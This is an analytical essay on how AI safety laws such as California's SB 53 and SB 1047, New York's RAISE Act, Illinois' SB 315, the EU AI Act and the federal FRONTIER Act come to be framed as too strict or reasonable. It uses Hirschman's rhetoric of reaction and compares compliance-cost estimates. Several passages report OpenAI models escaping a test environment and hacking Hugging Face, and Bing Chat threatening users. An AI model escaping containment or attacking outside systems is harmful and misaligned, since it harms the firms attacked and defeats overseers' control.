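# How AI rules come to be seen as too strict or reasonable: industry, public opinion and the politics of regulatory stringency

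## What regulatory stringency means and which AI rules are in dispute

Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and the US Congress have written rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Most of these rules cover whether a developer must publish its safety plans, report accidents, or let an outsider check its work. Companies, legislators and campaigners disagree about how strict the rules are, and the dispute is often over a single clause.

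California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, is an example. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. Shortly before the final vote, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in their analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "takes a very light-touch approach". The committee had already passed an earlier version 10–0. Three trade associations (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) complained about the bill's $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error which is excessive". Both descriptions fit the text, because the staff were describing what developers have to do, which is mostly to publish documents, while the associations were describing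 the penalty a developer could face for getting those documents wrong.

### Five dimensions of stringency

Regulatory stringency is how much a rule demands. It is easier to compare in five parts: whom the rule covers, what it requires of them, whether the duties apply before or after a model's release, how large the penalties are, and who enforces the rule and with what powers. Legislators can tighten one of these and loosen another in the same bill.

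AI laws usually use numerical thresholds to define which models and companies they cover. The enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. Developers can work out in advance whether they will cross a compute threshold like this one, but computing power is only a proxy for danger, and the committee's staff noted that more efficient training may bring dangerous models below the threshold. Many laws add a revenue threshold, which is $500 million a year in SB 53, so that the heavier duties apply only to big companies.

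The mildest requirements are disclosure duties, which require a developer to publish how it handles risk. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that sets out its own protocols for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It does not specify how good the protocols must be. Incident reporting rules are stricter, because they require the developer to tell a public authority within a fixed time when something goes wrong.

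How strict an independent audit is depends largely on what the auditor checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes two kinds of outside review. Each year an auditor would check whether a large developer had complied with its own framework. For the very largest developers, a federally licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough, which the bill defines as keeping a model's expected benefits above its catastrophic risk. A company with an undemanding framework could in principle pass the audit and fail the verifier's assessment.

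The most demanding arrangement is pre-release approval, in which a regulator must approve a product before it is released, as with new medicines. None of the six rules in the table goes that far. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closest because it would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, though developers would have assessed that risk themselves.

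The table's New York entries follow the amended statute in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois entries draw on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) and the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Before or after release | Highest penalty | Enforcement |
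|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024), per the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train; operators of computing clusters | Safety protocols, a shutdown capability, outside audits, customer checks by cluster operators | Duties start before training; ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | 10% of the training compute cost, 30% for repeat offences | Attorney General; a new state board to update the scope and set audit standards |
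| SB 53, California (2025), per AGORA | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million annual revenue | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days (24 hours if life is in imminent danger); no audit | Transparency report by the day of release; other duties continue afterwards | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Attorney General only |
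| RAISE Act, New York (as amended 2026), per the New York State Senate | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Much as SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus a filed statement of ownership and contacts | Filing before a large developer operates in the state; transparency report by release; incident reports afterwards | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General; a state office with power to write further rules |
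| SB 315, Illinois (2026), per LegiScan and Illinois Senate Republicans | Mainly large frontier developers, above $500 million | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, yearly independent audit | Transparency report before release; audits recur yearly | Civil penalties, with a separate amount for later violations | Incident reports go to the Attorney General and the state emergency agency; outside auditors check compliance |
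| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (Articles 51–55 and 101) | All providers of such models; heavier duties above 10^25 operations or by designation | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; for the heavier tier, evaluations, risk mitigation, security, incident reports | Before release and throughout the model's life; no approval | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
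| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (proposed 2026), per the U.S. House of Representatives | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier tiers by revenue and AI spending | Transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours; frameworks and audits for large developers; licensed verifiers for the largest | Transparency report by release; government may suspend development or use if catastrophe is imminent | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order | Commerce Department, US Attorney General, state attorneys general who opt in |

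The Illinois threshold comes from MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026). The $10 million figure for the federal bill comes from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

### Strict for whom, and on what

Two hypothetical companies can help compare how strict the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 are. Each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. One is a start-up with $60 million in revenue that has spent $1.5 billion on AI over the past three years. The other is a retail group with $50 billion in annual revenue that has spent $800 million on AI over the same period.

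The start-up's revenue is below SB 53's threshold for large developers. It must still report serious incidents and publish a short report with each model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers. The federal bill classes developers as "large" if they have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The start-up meets both conditions, so it would have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit, and would be subject to fines that accumulate daily.

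The retailer, by contrast, faces stricter rules under SB 53, which treats it as a large developer with the full set of duties. The federal bill puts it in the lowest tier, with no framework or audit required, because it has spent less than $1 billion on AI.

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, therefore asks less paperwork of the retailer than SB 53 does, but it is considerably stricter about incidents. If thieves copied the model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained system, and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require a report, because it counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only when death or bodily injury results. The FRONTIER Act counts the theft itself as an incident and requires a report within 72 hours. If the retailer reported it thirty days late, the maximum penalty would be about $30 million.

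Goodwin calls SB 1047 "a stricter version" of SB 53, and SB 1047's pre-release duties were also more demanding than the EU's rules for general-purpose models. But the EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, and its maximum fines rise with company size. A provider with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while a first offence under SB 1047 involving a model with $100 million in compute costs would have carried a penalty of at most $10 million. "Too strict" therefore means very little as a description of any of these laws unless the speaker names the dimension.

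### Frames, capture and preemption

A law can be strict on one dimension and lenient on another, so anyone who describes it has to choose which dimensions to emphasize. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations weigh more than others in the audience's judgement. Lawyers writing for clients framed Illinois' SB 315 in two ways. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it adds to an "emerging patchwork", the industry's usual word for differing state laws that one company must meet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. The first description implies that a company has three separate sets of rules to comply with, while the second implies only one. The table suggests that the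 laws are closer to a single set, with some exceptions such as the reporting deadlines and the Illinois audit.

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator is steered towards serving the regulated firms rather than the public. It can produce strict rules as well as weak ones, because an established company may welcome a requirement that its smaller rivals cannot afford. Capture is also hard to detect from a statute alone, since a revenue threshold may reflect either lobbying or a sincere wish to spare small companies. To guard against capture of its verifiers, the FRONTIER Act would require each one to demonstrate independence from the AI industry, and would have the Comptroller General report to Congress every year on whether that independence was real.

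Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois statutes as its targets. For the invented retailer, the Illinois audit would have disappeared with no federal audit to replace it. So a federal rule can add to the burden in one state and reduce it in another. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that an earlier draft turned the existing floor of state law into "a federal ceiling". Under floor preemption, stricter state laws survive. Trahan moved the bill to that form in November, according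 to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Three claims inside "too strict"

Even when critics name the dimension, the same label can express different complaints. In March 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned of "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. His warning combines a complaint about burden ("overly restrictive") with one about aim ("not calibrated for risk"). It helps to separate three claims, because different evidence is relevant to each.

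One claim is that a rule costs too much for what it achieves. The trade associations mostly made this claim in their letter on SB 53. Besides the fine, they objected to quarterly summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and they asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The extra cost is what matters, and it depends on what companies already do. Anthropic, a frontier developer that supported the bill, wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors already follow. If that is right, the added burden is small. Anthropic is well placed to know its own costs, but it also had an interest in the bill, which it argued would hold its competitors to the same standard.

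Another claim is that a rule comes too early. The committee's staff quote the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which measures based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and wanted any framework to rest on empirical evidence. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so the veto should not be read as a plea for delay. Someone who thinks a rule is premature may accept it later, and legislators can partly address the objection by phasing the rule in. For example, Illinois's law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin in 2028.

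The remaining claim, that a rule targets the wrong thing, can be an argument for more regulation. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous. The trade associations argued that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size", and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model. Taken at face value, their advice would have brought more companies under the full set of duties.

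Legislators who try to address one of these complaints can make another worse. Late amendments to SB 53 raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which spared mid-sized developers the heavier duties but made the law depend more on company size.

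## The arguments that make a rule sound excessive or reasonable

Critics of AI laws rarely say that they oppose safety. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, for example, he also called for action before any catastrophe. In a lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), the economist Albert Hirschman reasoned that when the public approves of a reform's goal, opponents will usually endorse the goal too, sincerely or not, and then argue that the reform itself is a mistake. He identified three arguments that opponents had used against the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state, and made them the subject of his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991).

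### Hirschman's three arguments and the reformers' versions

The perversity argument is that a reform will produce the opposite of its intended effect, not merely fall short or have unwanted side effects. Edmund Burke made it in 1790, when he predicted that the French Revolution would end in oligarchy instead of equality. The futility argument is that the reform will change nothing important. The jeopardy argument is that the reform, even if desirable in itself, would endanger something valuable. Hirschman had in mind the loss of an earlier reform, as when opponents of extending the vote warned that it would threaten individual liberty. In AI debates, the warning is more often about innovation or national security.

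Hirschman noted that a reform can hardly backfire and have no effect at the same time, so different critics tend to make the perversity and futility arguments. But critics can say that a rule is both useless and expensive without contradicting themselves.

Reviewers disagree about how much the scheme proves. An essay in The New York Review of Books calls the three objections mechanical and often wrong, and cites the historian Jacob Burckhardt, who in 1845 expected mass voting to bring a tyranny that would end history. A conservative review in Chronicles counters that the arguments on both sides sometimes have a basis in reality. Burke is a good example, since France did end up under a dictatorship. *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* argues that Hirschman described conservatism in general rather than reaction in particular. The scheme is still useful because classifying an argument helps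 show what evidence it needs, even though it doesn't refute the argument.

Hirschman also criticised reformers' own versions of these arguments. In an essay for The American Prospect, he described their claims that disaster will follow unless society acts at once, that history is moving in the reform's direction anyway, and that the reform will strengthen earlier achievements without harming them. He advised reformers to stop predicting disaster and claiming that history is moving their way, because both appeal to fear instead of judgement. He was more tolerant of the third claim, as long as reformers also looked for conflicts between the reform and earlier achievements.

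Hirschman also didn't want reformers to search endlessly for perverse effects. When US policymakers were considering automatic deductions of child support from absent fathers' wages, a memorandum listed ways in which fathers might respond, from working off the books to taking on new identities. Hirschman replied that being able to imagine such responses is very weak evidence of how common they will be. Much the same applies to predictions about how AI developers will respond to a law.

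### What critics predict, and when they would be right

Critics often predict that AI laws will stifle innovation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes an August 2024 letter in which Rep. Zoe Lofgren and seven other Democratic members of Congress told Newsom they were "very concerned" about SB 1047's effect on California's innovation economy. In a January 2025 order on AI, President Trump set out to revoke federal policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation".

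The claim that a rule will stifle innovation is usually a jeopardy argument. SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes, so lost innovation would have been a separate harm, not a reversal of that aim. The claim becomes a perversity argument if critics say the rule would make AI less safe, for example by moving engineers from safety research to paperwork. The jeopardy argument is correct if developers would abandon or delay work worth more than the harm the rule prevents. Compliance costs alone can't establish that. For a disclosure law like SB 53, critics would also have to show that publishing a safety framework changes what developers build.

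Another prediction is that rules will entrench large firms. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face's CEO Says We Doesn't Need a New Regulatory Empire* (2026), a conservative commentary, warned that new rules might create an oligopoly for the dominant companies and crush open-source models, which outsiders can download and modify. This would defeat the purpose of a rule meant to restrain those companies, and it would mean that a rule meant to improve safety harms competition. The prediction depends on compliance having a large fixed cost that small developers must pay, so it is weaker against SB 53 than against the FRONTIER Act, which has a much lower revenue threshold for its heavier duties. Open-source developers of any size might struggle with a duty to be able to shut models down, because they can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

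The warning that developers will move away combines futility (the risky work would continue elsewhere) with jeopardy (the place with the strict rule would lose jobs and tax revenue). Officials respond to such fears. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies. The warning is plausible if a law's reach depends on where a company does its work, and if moving is cheaper than complying. But if the law covers anyone who offers a model to local customers, a developer that moves its office is still covered. To escape the law, it would have to give up those customers too, which would be a much larger loss in California or the EU than in a small market.

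Rivalry with China can make a rule sound excessive. The AI Now Institute writes that Trump has presented regulation as a way for the United States to "lose" a global arms race. This argument works only if a rule slows American developers enough to matter relative to their lead, while Chinese developers face no comparable burden. A duty to report accidents within 72 hours would probably not cause such a delay, but a long pre-release review might. A rule that let less careful developers take the lead would also be counterproductive. The same rivalry can also support more government intervention. Mint's *A rogue hack and China at the door spark a great AI panic* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested trade restrictions on Chinese AI in response to free Chinese models allegedly built on the output of expensive American ones.

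The patchwork argument is that having many state rules, more than the strictness of any one of them, threatens a single national market. It is strongest when state laws conflict, so that obeying one means breaking another. The California, New York and Illinois laws don't conflict, since a developer that always works to the shortest incident deadline can meet all three. For these laws the problem is therefore extra cost, which a uniform federal rule would lower only if it didn't add larger duties of its own.

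Some critics say a new law would add nothing. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told Politico in September 2026 that existing law on cyberattacks was already working well. OpenAI's models had attacked his company in July, as Townhall points out, so he had more reason than most to want new protection, but he also runs a business that depends on open models. His position is a mild form of the futility argument, and it holds if existing law can punish the conduct and punishment afterwards is an adequate remedy. That may be true of hacking, where a victim can usually show damage. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe whose damage no company could pay for, and punishment also requires finding out who was responsible.

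Critics who say a rule comes too early may support it later, so their argument doesn't fit neatly into Hirschman's scheme. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples of this argument. Lofgren and her colleagues wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford University centre on geopolitics, called action against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem". Waiting is sensible if better evidence will arrive anyway and little irreversible harm will happen in the meantime.

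Casper and colleagues argue that waiting may not produce the evidence, because companies control much of it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. A disclosure rule would produce some of the missing evidence, so a lack of evidence is a poor reason to reject one, though it is a better reason to be careful about substantive restrictions, such as a ban on releasing certain models.

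The same paper compares Lofgren's letter with a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco. Both asked, in strikingly similar words, for firmer evidence before any action. The comparison shows that industries can benefit from demands for evidence, but not that the demand was wrong in the case of SB 1047. Whether it was wrong depends on what people knew about AI in 2024.

### Two ways to call a strict rule reactionary

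Hirschman used "reactionary" for people who oppose reform. In AI debates, opponents of regulation often make a similar charge against its supporters, and they can mean two different things by it.

One argument against a rule is that its supporters are hostile to progress. The word "reaction" has been used to make a similar charge. Hirschman traces it to Newton's third law of motion and explains that it became an insult during the French Revolution, when people who believed that history was moving forward used it against those who resisted. The AI versions include "Luddite", after the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, and "doomer", for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. A September 2023 Politico article by Laurie Clarke, cited by the AI Now Institute, had a headline about "Silicon Valley Doomers" shaping the British prime minister's AI plans.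 Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, titled a 2024 article *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*.

The best-known charge of this kind is harder to classify. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media quotes a passage in which Clark called AI "a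 real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

Sacks was accusing Anthropic of calculation, which is almost the opposite of calling it a Luddite. His post also combines charges of fear-mongering and regulatory capture, which could be true or false separately. Anthropic might sincerely believe its warnings and still benefit from rules that hurt its rivals, or it might exaggerate the danger and gain nothing. To support the first charge, Sacks would need evidence that the company's warnings went beyond what it knew or believed. To support the second, he would need to show that the rules it sought served its own interests at the public's expense. SB 53 fits the capture charge poorly because it spares most start-ups the heavier duties.

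Anthropic also did not consistently push for strict state laws. The AI Now Institute recalls that the company first opposed SB 1047 and then wrote, without much confidence, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025) describes similar rebuttals from the investor Reid Hoffman and from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

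"Reactionary" can also mean that lawmakers are reacting to an event in a panic, with whatever rule is available. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Mint described an "AI panic" in Washington that week. Two days after the disclosure, members of both parties introduced a House bill that would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that the government could use. On July 29, the Lawfare writer Kate Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. In September, Townhall objected to building policy "around fear, speculative catastrophe, and a dark fantasy".

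Speed alone doesn't make a rule bad, and a bill that appears within two days may have been in preparation for months. A more useful test is whether the rule would have prevented the event that prompted it. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* explains that the models were taking an internal test of hacking skills, with some of their usual refusals relaxed. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI later established that its own models were behind it. A kill switch would therefore have helped only if someone had known in time that the models needed to be switched off. Secure test environments would have addressed the cause more directly, and faster incident reports might have cleared up the confusion sooner.

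Some complaints about haste are about procedure. In June 2026, R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) quoted two policy analysts, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who objected to an "escalation of government intervention" against Anthropic and thought the objection held even for readers who disliked the company's regulatory strategy. The same week, Noble and McSherry (2026) wrote in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, that the administration's approach to AI safety was "haphazard at best". People who object this way might accept an equally strict rule if a legislature passed it after hearings.

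Critics can call a law premature before an incident, because there is too little evidence, and call it a panicked reaction afterward, because there is too much emotion. Together, these objections could rule out a law at any time, though they may come from different people. A critic can avoid this problem by saying in advance what evidence would justify a rule.

### How supporters make a rule sound moderate

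The most successful word used by supporters of regulation is probably "guardrails". A guardrail doesn't slow down a driver who stays on the road, so the metaphor suits a rule that matters only when something goes wrong, such as a duty to report serious incidents. It suits a yearly audit less well, because careful companies have to pay for that too.

Calling a rule "common sense" suggests that only an unreasonable person could disagree with it. Rep. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the kill-switch bill, suggested the same thing without the phrase when he wrote that "when AI goes rogue, humans should have the ability to turn it off". Hardly anyone disputes that principle, but it supports the bill only if the bill's details follow from it. The difficult questions are who decides that a model has gone rogue, and what the switch means for software that thousands of people have copied. Heidy Khlaaf, the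 AI Now Institute's chief scientist, had objected to the word "rogue" because OpenAI had assigned its models the hacking task.

Words like "baseline" can also hide the strict parts of a law. The AI Now Institute describes SB 1047 as an attempt to impose "baseline documentation and review requirements" on a very narrow class of models. This is accurate about whom the bill covered but omits much of what it required, such as a shutdown capability and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

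Supporters of a rule often make it seem ordinary by comparing AI with food, aircraft or medicines. Birhane and colleagues point out that regulation already covers transport, buildings, kitchen appliances and food. They also cite thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects and deaths because companies had not tested it properly. The disaster led to stricter rules for medicines in the 1960s. This example helps answer the charge that calls for regulation are just panic, because it shows that a disaster can reveal a real gap in the law.

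The comparison holds only if AI, like these products, can cause serious harm that a test before release can detect. Birhane and colleagues weaken their own analogy when they write that the technology "cannot be reliably tested". If they are right, a regulator could not approve a model the way it approves a drug. That might justify more caution, but through a different kind of rule. The medicine comparison also points towards approval before release, which is more than most supporters want and which none of these AI laws requires.

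The reformers' arguments that Hirschman criticised also appear in AI debates. After the Hugging Face attack, Common Dreams quoted an expert who asked what more evidence anyone needed that catastrophic risk was "a real and present danger". An argument from imminent danger is sound if serious harm is likely soon, the proposed rule would reduce it, and waiting would make it harder to prevent. The attack was evidence that capable models can get out of a test environment and into another company's systems. It was much weaker evidence about the chance of mass casualties, and no evidence about whether a particular bill would lower that chance.

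The EU AI Act is an official example of the claim that good things go together. Its stated purpose, quoted by Birhane and colleagues, is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and rights. Both aims can succeed if people avoid AI out of distrust and the law makes them trust it more. Where customers are already keen, or don't notice the law, protection may just add expense. Hirschman advised reformers to admit such tensions at the start.

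The argument that history is moving inevitably in one direction has largely passed from supporters of regulation to its opponents. Supporters of a law sometimes call regulation inevitable, but the AI Now Institute complains that industry and government have made AI's present course look inevitable and attempts to change it look pointless. When critics use this claim against a rule, they are making a form of the futility argument. The claim would be correct if no government could alter what developers build, but that is hard to reconcile with the warning that regulation will stifle innovation.

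Supporters also try to reassure companies that a rule only requires what good developers already do, as Anthropic argued about SB 53. This makes the rule seem easy to follow, but it invites the futility objection, because a law that changes nobody's behaviour prevents no harm. Supporters can answer that objection by showing that some developers fall short of the standard, or that competition would lead the others to abandon it.

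Even supporters use the jeopardy argument in Hirschman's original sense. When Brad Carson complained about a "federal ceiling", he was defending older state laws against a newer federal bill. He was right to the extent that the bill displaced state duties without replacing them.

### How often the critics' arguments appear in the news

Most of these examples come from people who were trying to win an argument, so they can't show how common each claim is. Birhane and colleagues tried to count them while looking for corporate capture, which they define broadly enough to include public relations campaigns, disregard for existing law, and governments that repeat the industry's framing. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, read 100 news articles for signs of them, and found 249 instances.

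They also recorded the "narratives" that people in the articles used to justify such behaviour and found at least one in 49 of the 100 articles. The most frequent was "Regulation stifles innovation", in 16%, followed by complaints about "red tape", in 15%. Appeals to the national interest, including the race with other countries, came third. The results differ sharply between the study's two samples.

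| Narrative | Hand-collected sample (25 articles) | Reuters sample (75 articles) | All 100 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any narrative | 52% | 48% | 49% |
| Regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% | 16% |
| Red tape | 28% | 11% | 15% |
| Competitiveness | 24% | 8% | 12% |
| Inconsistent rules | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The researchers drew the smaller sample at random from 100 articles that their own group had collected for their relevance to the subject. As expected, the main narratives are about twice as frequent there as in the Reuters articles. The difference is larger for some mechanisms, such as lobbying, which appears in 40% of the hand-collected articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. The combined percentages therefore depend partly on how many articles the team took from each source.

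The Reuters sample is more systematic, but it reflects the habits of a single news agency and includes only articles whose titles contained words such as "regulat", "musk" or "summit". It covers three periods, the last ending in March 2025, around international AI summits and the EU negotiations. That leaves out the final fight over SB 1047 in the late summer of 2024 and the passage of every later law in the previous section's table.

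The coding also required a good deal of judgement. Two people read each article independently. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. The final list is therefore more careful than the initial figures suggest, but another team might well produce a different one.

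One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty with narratives. A company said that localised regulation made it harder for its AI to understand regional languages and cultures. Birhane and colleagues call this self-contradictory, but it need not be, because if a privacy rule keeps a developer from training on local posts, the model may well learn less about how local people write.

The study treats the narratives as justifications for capture and doesn't check whether they were true in each case. It also doesn't count supporters' language, such as "guardrails" or comparisons with medicines, so it can't show which side's arguments dominate the news. The researchers didn't measure any effect on policy either. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the research team acknowledges that it cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture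 and citizens' loss of influence, although it says that one "seems to hint at" the other.

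## How compliance-cost figures are made and how well they predict

Critics often cite figures to support the claim that regulation stifles innovation. In 2021, a think tank estimated that the draft EU AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. In 2025, a US trade association calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion. Both are ex ante estimates, or forecasts, not ex post measurements of what a rule cost once in force. A few assumptions account for most of each total.

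### The basic calculation

Analysts usually estimate the cost of an AI rule by multiplying the number of AI systems, the share of them that the rule covers, and the cost of making one covered system comply. Some also add indirect losses, such as sales lost to delays or investment that goes elsewhere.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a country has 40,000 AI systems. Compliance costs €10,000 for each system the law covers, and the resulting delay costs the owner another €5,000 in lost sales. If the law covers 5% of systems, it affects 2,000 and costs €30 million. If it covers 25%, it affects 10,000 and costs €150 million. The total is five times as high, although the requirements for each covered system are the same.

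The cost per system also depends on what companies would have done without the law. If half of the €10,000 pays for tests they already run, the law adds only €5,000. The European studies call this overlap "business as usual".

### The dispute over the EU AI Act

Both sides of the European dispute take their figures from the same study, which the European Commission ordered before it proposed the Act in April 2021. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, listed the tasks the planned rules would create, estimated how many minutes each would take, and multiplied the total by an hourly wage of €32. This came to about 343 hours, or €10,977 a year, for an average system. Security tests, extra staff and purchased data raised the figure to €29,277, or 17% of the €170,000 that the team assumed an average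 system was worth.

To estimate the number of AI systems in Europe, the team divided commercial forecasts of AI investment by €170,000. The higher forecast, €66 billion for 2025, implies about 390,000 systems. Compliance would then cost €11.4 billion if the law covered every system and no company already did any of the required work. The lower forecast gives €5.5 billion, so the choice of forecast alone can halve the estimate.

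The €31 billion estimate came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, its analyst Benjamin Mueller put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025. His five-year total almost exactly matches €31.3 billion, the sum of the highest yearly projections by Renda and colleagues. He also predicted that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. A 17% increase in costs would have that effect only if buyers were quite sensitive to price.

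Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), the Brussels think tank that had led the original study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They objected that the main duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, which the study had assumed to be 10% of the total, and that companies already did some of the required work. Applying the 10% share alone reduces the €11.4 billion figure for 2025 to about €1.1 billion.

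The European Commission arrived at an even lower figure in its impact assessment. It dropped the €10,733 per system for accuracy and robustness, reasoning that companies have to make sure their products work anyway. It treated another €7,764, for human oversight, as a running cost for the system's users. That left around €10,000, which it cut by a third to account for what companies would do without the rules.

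| Estimate for 2025 | Share of AI systems covered | Cost as a share of a system's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller | All | 17% | €10.9 billion |
| Renda and colleagues, with 10% coverage | 10% | 17% | About €1.1 billion |
| European Commission | 5–15% | 4–5% | €100–500 million, plus about €100 million for outside checks |

The share of AI systems assumed to be covered affects the total cost estimate most. Assuming that the rules cover 5% to 15% of systems instead of all of them reduces the total by a factor of between 7 and 20, while using the Commission's lower cost per system reduces it by a factor of about four.

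Nobody knew in 2021 what share of AI systems would count as high-risk, because lawmakers hadn't settled the list of high-risk uses. A paper by Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, quotes the original study's statement that the proportion was unknown. Mueller wrote in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that "the debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". But his own estimate doesn't support his total. He classed about 35% of the economy, by value, as high-risk sectors. If AI investment is spread evenly across the economy, 35% coverage would give a total of about €11 billion over five years. CEPS thought even 35% was far too high, since the draft covered particular uses and not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place.

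Mueller had a better case on small firms. The draft required providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. Renda and colleagues estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. Mueller's figure of up to €400,000 for a small business seems to be the sum of the highest set-up estimate and one year's maintenance. He calculated that this would consume about 40% of the profits of a firm with a turnover of €10 million.

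Commission staff left this cost out because, they said, most companies that make AI systems already have quality management in place. That is plausible for a medical device manufacturer but much less so for a start-up, so the Commission's €6,000 to €7,000 per system and Mueller's €400,000 could both be roughly right, for different companies. The original study warned that the expense of quality management might deter new entrants. CEPS added that a firm pays the set-up cost once and can reuse the procedures for later products. The study left out legal fees, and called it "almost futile" to estimate one-off costs while the requirements were still vague.

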